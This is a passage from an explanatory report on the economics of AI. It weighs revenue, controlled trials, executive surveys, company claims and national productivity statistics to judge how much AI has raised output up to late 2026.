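| Users gain far more than they pay | +$900,000 | 0 | Worth $1 million |
| A firm uses AI to bargain down its freelancers' pay | +$200,000 | −$300,000 | None |

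In the first case, an insurer tries an AI assistant for a year and its clerks ignore it. The trial may still have been sensible. If it had a one-in-five chance of leading to savings of $2 million, it was worth $400,000 on average. But the AI vendor stops earning revenue from such trials once they end.

In the second, two advertising agencies each pay $50,000 for AI that polishes their bids for the same clients. Each wins as many contracts as before, but neither cancels for fear of losing contracts to the other. AI companies could earn this kind of revenue for years without making anyone more productive.

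In the third case, 1,000 engineers pay $100 each, and each does extra work worth $1,000. The developer's revenue is a tenth of the value of that extra work. If the engineers used a free version, the developer would have no revenue.

In the fourth, a publisher pays freelancers $900,000 a year for product descriptions. It buys an AI system, threatens to replace them with it, and gets them to write the same descriptions for $600,000. The publisher is better off only because the freelancers are worse off. If it had replaced them and they had found other useful work, that work would have been extra output. Income can also move between competitors, as when a shop uses AI to write better advertisements and takes customers from the shop next door.

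Revenue can therefore overstate or understate what AI adds. To find out which, researchers have to measure the work itself.

### Experiments on particular tasks

The best-known early study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during chats, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 34% for novices, according to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), while the most experienced agents gained little speed and lost a little quality. This is probably because the tool was trained on the best agents' conversations, so its suggestions gave beginners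 methods that the experts mostly knew already.

That tool dates from 2020 and 2021, so the size of its effect is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The pattern of larger gains for beginners may last longer.

Programming has had more trials than most kinds of work. The results vary widely, partly because the trials tested different people and tools.

| Trial | People | What the researchers compared | Result with AI (95% range) |
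| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code completion at three companies | 4,867 developers | Developers with and without access, chosen at random | 26% more tasks completed (6% to 46%) |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Tasks with AI allowed or banned, chosen at random | Tasks took 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | The same | Tasks took 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
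| METR, late 2025, new developers | 47 | The same | Tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

The first row comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. The AI suggested the next few lines of code as developers typed. Each trial's estimate was too imprecise to be convincing alone, and even the combined estimate is consistent with anything from a small gain to a very large one. An earlier trial by Peng and colleagues found that programmers with a similar tool finished a set exercise 56% faster. A smaller gain in real companies is not surprising, because ordinary work includes many things that a set exercise leaves out.

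METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial that sceptics cite most. In early 2025 it paid 16 programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed their planned tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They worked more slowly with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. Their knowledge of the projects left AI less to contribute, and they spent time checking and correcting what it wrote.

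This is good evidence that people can misjudge their own gains, in this case by about 40 percentage points. Sixteen people working on familiar code are an unusual group, so the result is weak evidence about programmers in general. It is even weaker evidence about the tools of late 2026.

Outside programming, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either a human partner or an AI agent, and the teams made 11,024 advertisements. People working with AI made 50% more advertisements per worker and wrote better text, but their images were no better and their advertisements were more alike. The 50% gain in output may not raise sales, because extra advertisements help an advertiser only if customers respond to them.

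### Why the newer trials are harder to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial appeared to have gone from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster. METR reports this as a speedup of "-18%", meaning 18% less time, but the minus sign is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the estimate for these developers as essentially unchanged.

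METR calls the new data "very weak evidence" of how much faster developers now work, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to 9 hours each and the other three to 2 hours each, reducing the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer leaves the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

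METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low. It also found that developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken, because they worked on other tasks while they waited. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI.

Asking people how much time AI saves them can overstate the gain. Suppose a programmer uses an agent to build a chart of website visits in one hour, and building it by hand would have taken 20. If she would never have built it without AI, and the chart is worth three hours of her time, she has gained two hours rather than 19. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimates of the effort behind AI-assisted code as an upper limit on the time saved.

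In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a 30% gain in March 2025. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly earlier participants had misjudged their gains. The rise over the year is more believable than the doubling, because people who exaggerate by a similar amount each time can still notice an improvement.

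None of these trials tested the agents on sale in late 2026, which can work unattended for much longer. Researchers at Stanford registered *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026) in August, before the trial started. Until trials like this produce results, the best randomised evidence will be at least several months behind the products customers are buying.

### What executives report

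Faster workers don't necessarily make a firm more productive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on firms. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, conducted with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firms using some form of AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
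| Executives who saw no effect on productivity in the past three years | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Expected effect on productivity over the next three years | +2.3% | +1.9% | +0.9% | +0.9% | +1.4% |

The average effect of AI on productivity over the past three years was a gain of 0.29%. Executives chose from five answers, and the economists counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one, meaning more than 5%, as 7.5%. Since 89% reported no effect, the other 11% must have reported an average gain of about 2.6%. The method would understate very large gains, because a 30% gain would still count as 7.5%.

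This survey counts many activities as using AI, from writing text with chatbots to image processing and robots. The executives surveyed used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In this survey, 78% of American firms used AI, but a US government survey with a different sample and different questions put the share at 18% of businesses in December 2025. The share of firms using AI is therefore a poor guide to how much work they do with it.

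The strengths of these surveys are that central bank staff knew who the respondents were, the respondents were unpaid, and their past forecasts of their own sales had been fairly accurate. But executives routinely forecast next year's sales, so that accuracy may not carry over to the unfamiliar task of separating AI's effect from everything else that happened over three years. Most of those three years also came before companies had capable AI agents.

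The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three years, about five times the small gain they had seen so far, and employment to fall by 0.7%. Their answers therefore give some support to both sides.

### Better firms adopt first

Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. Most of those firms were ahead before they bought any AI, so a simple comparison with firms that don't use it would overstate its value.

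Suppose firms that adopt AI go from $200,000 of output per worker to $206,000 in a year, while firms that don't adopt it go from $150,000 to $154,500. Both groups grew by 3%, so there is no sign that AI helped, even though the adopters end up 33% ahead. Comparing changes in this way, which economists call difference-in-differences, is much better than comparing levels, but it can still mislead if the adopters were already growing faster. In the British data, firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI, but it is hard to tell whether AI raised their growth or faster growth led them to use AI.

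*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large American companies between 2016 and 2025 and found that deeper adoption did not consistently go with higher revenue per employee. The paper suggests that the gains may not have arrived yet, or that, outside the technology sector, firms with less productive employees may be keener on AI. The second explanation would hide a real gain, just as early adoption by strong firms would exaggerate one, so a simple correlation can't show whether AI raises productivity.

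In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government payroll records. They chose workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. They then compared changes in pay and hours between workers who used chatbots and similar workers who did not.

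By December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, they found no difference in either. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no difference for people who used chatbots every day or for people who reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or dismiss more people than others, and those workplaces did not account for the fall in young workers' employment in these occupations.

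Workers did use chatbots. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few moved to change the average.

The Danish results are strong evidence against large early effects of chatbots on wages and jobs, but much weaker evidence against modest gains in output. The payroll records contain pay and hours, and the economists had no company sales figures after 2022. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3%. If workers had received half the value of that saving in higher pay, their earnings would have risen by 1.5%, which is too small for the 2026 version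 to rule out. If employers or their customers had kept all of it, pay would not have changed.

### Where the 95% claim came from

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI projects earned nothing, and technology shares fell. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Investors read the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not exactly what it found (Fortune, 2025). The researchers looked at more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences (Virtualization Review, 2025).

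The report states that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The nearest thing to a source for this is a set of figures about custom AI systems for particular business tasks:

1. 60% of organisations had evaluated such a system.
2. 20% had reached a pilot.
3. 5% had put one into production.

The 95% therefore seems to include organisations that had never tried a custom system. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. If the percentages come from the 52 organisations interviewed, the successful 5% is only two or three organisations.

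"Zero return" also doesn't match the definition of success, which required users or executives to have reported a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A system that saved a little money would count as a failure, and so would one that saved a lot if nobody mentioned the savings in the interview.

Ordinary chatbots did much better, with nearly 40% of organisations having deployed them. At more than 90% of the companies surveyed, workers regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. The report says these tools mainly help individuals rather than company profits. It also describes some customers saving $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced work.

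Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* that he had read the report several times and could not work out where the 95% came from. The researchers also had an interest in the result, because they blamed the failures on systems that don't learn or remember and recommended technology that includes NANDA's own framework for connecting AI agents.

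It is still believable that many companies struggled in early 2025 to move custom AI systems from pilots into daily use, but this is a much smaller claim. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the technology advisory firm ISG, supports it. The report found that 31% of the use cases studied had reached full production, twice the share of a year earlier, but that only one in four initiatives was achieving the return on growth its owners expected. New technology often falls short of expectations, and the initiatives that did so may still have earned a return.

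### What AI companies say about their own work

AI developers use their own products more heavily than almost anyone else, so their experience may be an early sign of what other firms will see. But because they sell those products, they benefit from evidence that their agents can do skilled work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

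| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring the training of a model | | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for customers | | 25% |

Doubling success rates in seven months is a large improvement, and a company that only wanted to advertise would probably have left out the 25%. But these are estimates of how often agents succeed on tasks that staff chose to give them. Those tasks may get easier or harder as staff learn what agents are good at. Human help also remains important on longer work. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

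The success rate is also higher than the share of time saved. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agents complete 46. That spares the researchers 138 hours of work, minus the time someone spends describing all 100 tasks and checking all 100 results.

| Time to describe and check each task | Total supervision | Hours saved out of 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
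| 15 minutes | 25 hours | 113 (38%) |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 38 (13%) |
| 83 minutes | 138 hours | 0 |

This assumes that failed attempts are useless. If a researcher can finish a half-done task more quickly than starting again, the savings are larger.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI bears only the cost of serving its own models. If that cost were 15% of the price, as Anthropic's was in the first half of 2026, the median researcher's AI use would cost OpenAI about $90,000 a year. An outside company would have to pay closer to the full $600,000, so a way of working that makes financial sense inside OpenAI could lose money elsewhere.

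Other technology companies mostly publish how much they use AI. *Vibe Coding* lists several examples, including Google, where AI generates 75% of new code, and the payments company Stripe, whose agents produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code. The review rightly separates these measures of adoption from measures of effect. A company where AI writes 75% of new code could be producing four times as much code as before or the same amount, depending on how much people still write, and the percentage doesn't show whether the software got better.

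### Why faster tasks may not reach the accounts

Checking is only one of the ways in which a gain can shrink between a worker's desk and a company's profit. Another is that most jobs include work that AI doesn't speed up. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, total output per hour is multiplied by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Software.com monitored 250,000 developers and found that the median developer wrote code for 52 minutes a day, about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled the speed of that work alone, output would rise by about 6%. Even if the code appeared instantly, the gain would be only 12%. Newer agents also test software and write documents, so AI can speed up a larger share of the work and the possible gain is much greater.

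Faster coding can also slow the rest of the work, because there is more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company's "2x mandate" and identified human review as the bottleneck. To get the full benefit, a company in that position has to change how it reviews code, perhaps by using AI there too or by checking only the riskiest changes.

Such reorganisation costs money before it earns any. If a firm spends $2 million this year on retraining staff and redesigning its work, and gains $1 million a year from next year on, its profit falls at first and it needs two years of gains to recover the cost. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks, which adds to output only if those tasks are useful. Some also had new tasks because of AI, such as checking what it produced.

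A productivity gain can look like a loss when output is measured by revenue. Suppose ten people at a research agency produce 100 reports a year and sell them for $10,000 each. With AI, the same ten people produce 150, but competitors have the same tools and the price falls to $6,000. The agency's annual revenue falls from $1 million to $900,000.

| | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports per employee | 10 | 15 |
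| Price per report | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Sales per employee | $100,000 | $90,000 |

If each employee at an agency produces 50% more reports but the price of a report falls by 40%, sales per employee fall by 10%, and the agency's clients get most of the benefit. This gain in output doesn't show up in studies that use revenue per employee, such as the one on S&P 500 firms. That is a serious weakness, and it will be worst in industries where AI has cut prices the most.

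In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives and found that perceived productivity gains were larger than measured ones. One explanation is that sales take time to catch up. Another is that some of the perceived gains don't exist, given how badly METR's programmers judged their own speed.

### What renewals and spending add

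Repeat purchases are better evidence that a product is useful than first purchases, because the customer has already used it. Spending by Anthropic's existing customers rose roughly ninefold, which is hard to explain if most of them found the product useless. The rise fits the third case at the start of this section much better than the first, but it doesn't rule out a race between rivals or a transfer from workers.

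Usage figures are less convincing evidence that AI raises output. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that weekly users of customised versions of ChatGPT and shared project spaces rose nineteenfold during the year, and that the bank BBVA regularly used more than 4,000 customised versions. But employees may use AI because their managers want them to. Shopify made using AI "a baseline expectation" for all staff. Amazon kept an internal leaderboard of AI use until employees began running agents needlessly to climb it, which raised costs without getting more work done.

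Some large buyers of AI have begun to question the return on their spending. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year, and its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending had not led to a measurable increase in projects completed. This is only one company, but it illustrates how spending can grow quickly before anyone knows whether it is worthwhile.

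How much the purchase has to achieve depends on its price.

| Worker | Yearly cost of the worker | Yearly cost of AI | Gain needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office worker with a basic subscription | $80,000 | $240 | 0.3% |
| Programmer who uses agents often | $200,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| Researcher using as much as OpenAI's median, at list prices | $500,000 | $600,000 | 120% |

A basic subscription can pay for itself with a productivity gain too small for any of the firm surveys or payroll studies to detect, so their failure to find large effects is no reason to expect those customers to cancel. But heavy use of agents has to make people far more productive to pay for itself, and a company should be able to see a gain of 20% in the number of projects it finishes or the number of people it needs. Anthropic's usage-based sales are much larger than its subscription sales, so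 its revenue depends mostly on customers who will eventually be able to tell whether AI is worth what they spend on it.

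## What national statistics show

If AI makes enough firms more productive, output per hour should rise across the economy. Statisticians also adjust output for price changes, so falling prices don't hide a gain as they can in company accounts. But these figures mix the effect of AI with the effects of everything else that happened that year.

### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

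Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. It rises when people work more efficiently, but also when they have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output divided by a combined measure of labour and capital, where capital means equipment, buildings, software and similar assets. Economists use growth accounting to split labour productivity growth into three parts:

growth in output per hour = capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour + labour's share of income × growth in workers' skills + TFP growth

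In symbols,

g(Y/H) = α · g(K/H) + (1 − α) · g(Q) + g(A)

where g means growth rate, Y is output, H is hours, K is capital, α is capital's share of income, Q is the average skill of the workforce and A is TFP. Nobody can observe A directly. Statisticians calculate it as whatever growth the other terms don't explain, so it also contains any errors in measuring them.

Suppose 20 people run a data centre with 10,000 chips, and the owner adds 10,000 identical chips without hiring anyone. The data centre can now sell twice as much computing per hour of work, although neither the chips nor the staff have improved. A whole country's output per hour can rise in the same way. If capital earns 40% of income and companies increase capital per hour worked by 5%, output per hour rises by 2% with no change in total factor productivity (TFP). That gain is real, but companies have to buy the extra capital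 and, in the case of chips, replace it every few years.

AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) when it lets people produce more from the same hours and equipment. An insurer's AI assistant raises TFP if the extra claims it helps clerks settle are worth more than the computing it uses.

### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, in two ways. Building data centres adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone finds the AI useful. Using AI adds to GDP later, and only if it helps people produce more. Financing can sustain the contribution from construction for as long as investors are willing to provide it, but it cannot sustain the contribution from use.

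Imports reduce the amount that AI investment adds to GDP. GDP equals consumption plus investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre in the US with $6 billion of imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by only $4 billion. The effect on GDP is harder to calculate for an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan, because part of its price pays for design work in the US.

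GDP growth also depends on how much AI investment changes from year to year. In a $30 trillion economy, a rise in AI investment from $400 billion to $700 billion adds one percentage point to growth before subtracting imports, or 0.4 points if 60% of the extra spending goes on imports. If investment then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to the next year's growth. If it falls back to $400 billion, the drop subtracts about as much from growth as the rise added.

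These distinctions help explain two seemingly contradictory estimates for 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of the year. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to growth for the whole year at close to zero. Furman's figure includes ordinary computers and software and does not subtract imports, whereas Hatzius's does. Neither figure measures how much AI helped its users.

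### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which covers private businesses outside farming.

| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

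Productivity grew faster in 2025 than in the 2010s, when growth was weak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which uses a slightly wider measure, puts 2025 growth at 2.1%, the same as the average since 1947.

Labour productivity grew 2.2% in 2025. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 points of that growth, a more skilled workforce 0.4 points and TFP 0.8 points (the parts don't add up to the total because of rounding). Capital therefore contributed slightly more than TFP, consistent with Indeed Hiring Lab's conclusion that capital spending, including spending on AI, drove productivity growth more than efficiency did. But capital had contributed more in 2024, at 1.1 points, so these figures don't show a surge caused by data centres. In 2024, the latest year with detailed figures, information-processing equipment added only 0.3 points to the growth of capital.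 Capital's share of income is about 40%, so that equipment added roughly 0.1 points to output growth.

US productivity growth shows no clear acceleration during 2026, although the latest quarter looks much stronger. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, or about 0.9% in three months, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Over the full year to that quarter, it rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth over four quarters had been about 3% at the start of 2026.

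The Bureau of Labor Statistics may also revise the 3.6% figure. It first put second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, but by November the figure was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The first-quarter figure went from 0.3% to 0.8%. The bureau also revised annual TFP growth for all private business in 2024 from 1.3% to 1.5%, and its March 2026 release gives 1.6%.

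### Britain and the euro area

British output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as output rose by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5%, according to McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles in *Q3 2026*. This figure covers the whole economy, so it is not strictly comparable with the US one. The industries that contributed most to GDP growth that quarter were administrative services, information and communication, and professional services, all of which employ many people in work that AI can speed up. This industry breakdown fits the case for AI better than most of the US evidence does, but it covers only one quarter and measures growth in output, not productivity.

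Britain also shows how much the figures depend on how statisticians measure hours worked. Output per hour has risen by 8.8% since 2019 under the method they adopted that quarter, but by 3.4% under the old survey of workers, which records more hours. The difference is about 0.7 percentage points a year.

Productivity has grown more slowly in the euro area. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, reports that output grew by about 1.5% in 2025 and employment by about 0.7%, so output per worker rose by less than 1%. Some countries did much better. Nieuws.nl's *Arbeidsproductiviteit Nederland stijgt 2,5% in 2025* (2026) reports that productivity at Dutch businesses rose 2.5% after two years of falls, with trade and manufacturing contributing most.

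Companies in all these economies can buy much the same AI, so its availability can't explain the differences in productivity growth. Firms in some countries may use it more, but US productivity was growing faster than the euro area's long before generative AI.

### How large an effect to expect

Economists often estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying the share of tasks it affects, the labour cost it saves on each, and labour's share of total cost. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated the share of tasks affected by multiplying the share that AI could affect by the fraction of those that firms would find it profitable to hand over within ten years.

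In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher figures from other studies into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. The right-hand column below uses illustrative round numbers that give a similar result.

| Input | Acemoglu | Illustrative higher case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 50% |
| Portion worth handing to AI within ten years | 23% | 60% |
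| Labour cost saved on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of total cost | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Total TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.4% |
| Average gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.6 points |

Acemoglu's calculation is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%. The higher case gives a gain almost ten times as large, mostly because the first two inputs together raise the share of tasks that firms hand to AI from 4.6% to 30%. The larger saving per task multiplies the result by only 1.5.

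The 23% figure is clearly out of date. It comes from research on computer vision, in which a company had to pay to adapt a model to each task. By 2026 a worker could use one general model for many tasks through a cheap subscription. The 19.9% figure is also out of date, because it rests on 2023 ratings of what chatbots could speed up at the time. Agents can now complete some tasks that would take a person several hours. A new figure would still have to exclude most physical work, such as nursing or bricklaying.

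It is less clear that the 27% saving is too low. Acemoglu averaged the results of early experiments, and some later trials have found larger savings while others have found none. The cost of the AI and of checking its work also has to be subtracted from the saving.

The labour share of nonfarm business output was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947. Over the year, productivity rose by 2.2% while hourly pay after inflation fell by 0.1%. The labour share doesn't depend directly on what AI can do. Firms using AI to replace workers could produce this pattern, but so could the rise in consumer prices that followed higher energy costs.

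An updated estimate would therefore be well above Acemoglu's, though the size of the gap depends on how quickly firms change the way they work. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more in the long run than cheaper office work.

An effect of 0.07 points a year would be too small to see in the national figures, since choosing between two British measures of hours makes ten times as much difference. An effect of 0.6 points a year should become visible within several years. The gain that executives reported to central banks in late 2025 works out at about 0.1 points a year, close to Acemoglu's estimate, although most of it came before capable agents.

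### Does AI explain growth since 2025?

US business productivity fell at an annual rate of 1.0% in the first quarter of 2025, then rose at 4.5% in the second and 5.2% in the third. AI use did not swing like that, so most of the third-quarter jump probably had other causes. News reports still often link rising productivity to AI. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* attributed the jump to heavy investment in AI.

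A longer period is more informative, but the timing of the productivity acceleration still fits poorly with AI adoption. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and finds average growth of 2.7% a year from then until late 2025. ChatGPT had only just appeared at the start of that period, and the US Census Bureau found that fewer than 5% of businesses were using AI in late 2023. The share in its survey had risen to 18% by December 2025, partly because the Bureau had changed the question. Yet TFP growth in 2025 was about half what it had been in 2024.

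The 18% is a share of firms, with a corner shop counted the same as a bank. If AI users were typical in size, they would need an average productivity gain of about 5.6% to raise national productivity by 1%. Larger firms use AI more, so users probably account for much more than 18% of output and would need a smaller gain.

If using AI were the main cause, TFP should have risen in many industries, especially those that use it most. It rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, according to a government release that Targeted News Service summarised. In 2024, it rose in 13 of 21, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025).

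| US industry | Labour productivity growth | Why it is weak evidence for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 13.7% per worker, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | The average since 2010 was already 7.7%, and the industry includes data centres |
| Wholesale trade | 4.4% per hour in 2025 | TFP had fallen by 1.2% in 2024, so some of the gain may be a recovery |
| Retail trade | 2.9% per hour in 2025 | TFP had already risen by 6.0% in 2024, before most firms used AI |
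| Manufacturing | 0.9% per hour, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | There is little growth to explain |

The figures for the information sector come from the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The trade figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), except those for total factor productivity, which come from the bureau's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024*.

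The information sector is the best candidate for an AI effect because it contains many software companies, whose staff were among the first to use AI heavily. It has 1.8% of US jobs but produces about 5% to 6% of GDP. Its output per worker grew 6 percentage points faster than usual, which would add about 0.3 points to growth in the whole economy. Output per worker in the whole economy grew by 2.2%, about 1 point above its average since 2010, so the information sector could explain roughly a third of the extra growth.

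Some of the industry's growth in output per worker came from adding chips to data centres, which does not make anyone more efficient. In 2024, the industry's capital grew by 6.5% and its labour shrank by 0.9%, while its total factor productivity (TFP) rose by only 0.8%. TFP growth well above 0.8% in 2026 would be much better evidence that AI had made the industry more efficient.

Wholesale trade led TFP growth in 2025, although it is not among the industries whose firms report the most AI use. Part of its gain could still come from the AI boom. Andrew Bernard and Teresa Fort found that US statistics count some companies that design goods and have them made abroad as wholesalers. Sales of imported AI equipment might therefore appear as wholesale output.

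The business cycle could explain part of the rebound in mid-2025. When demand recovers faster than firms hire, they work their existing staff and equipment harder, and output per hour rises for a while. This explains the whole year less well, because output per unit of capital fell by 0.1%, which doesn't suggest that firms were using their equipment unusually hard.

US businesses increased output by 2.5% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while hours rose by only 0.2%. When firms stop hiring, they have fewer beginners, so the average worker is more productive. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that a lack of hiring is holding productivity back. That could happen if fewer people move to jobs that suit them better. AI might also be affecting productivity by leading some firms not to hire. To test this,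 researchers need to know whether hours fell most in the occupations where AI does the most work.

**Measurement error.** In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked between mid-2024 and late 2025 but left output unchanged. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average measured productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The revision to hours raised measured productivity without any change in actual productivity. If the surveys behind these figures miss some workers, such as recent immigrants, but the output figures include what those workers produce, measured productivity growth will still be too high.

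AI has probably contributed to productivity growth in software and other information businesses. The figures for the whole economy up to late 2026 can be explained without a large effect from AI, and the slowdown in total factor productivity growth in 2025 is evidence against a large effect that year. The figures are still compatible with AI having added a few tenths of a percentage point to productivity growth.

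### The case for delayed gains

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a broadly useful technology pays off only after firms have retrained staff, reorganised their work and developed new products. They attribute weak early productivity figures to this delay and to the omission of most of this investment from output in national statistics.

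Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For one year, it has ten of them redesign the work instead.

| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers redesigning the work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% during the redesign, although the ten workers are producing something valuable. Afterwards it rises to 15% above its original level. TFP growth is then overstated, because statisticians count the extra goods but not the earlier investment that made them possible. On a graph, the dip and later rise form a J shape.

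Computers are the main precedent. Robert Solow said in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software would raise the level of total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

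The J-curve argument is plausible for AI, but it can become impossible to disprove if its supporters treat slow growth as the dip and fast growth as the payoff. Anyone who attributes 2025's growth to AI and that year's weak total factor productivity to the J-curve needs to say which industries were at which stage.

The hidden investment also has to be large enough to offset the missing growth. US businesses outside farming produce about $24 trillion a year. To hide half a point of growth for one year, they would have to make about $120 billion more uncounted investment than the year before. To hide it for five years in a row, they would have to raise uncounted investment by a total of $600 billion a year. Customers outside the industry were paying roughly $130 billion to $260 billion a year for AI worldwide in late 2026. A dip of one or two years is therefore plausible, but a much longer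 one would need direct evidence that firms were spending that much time and money on reorganisation.

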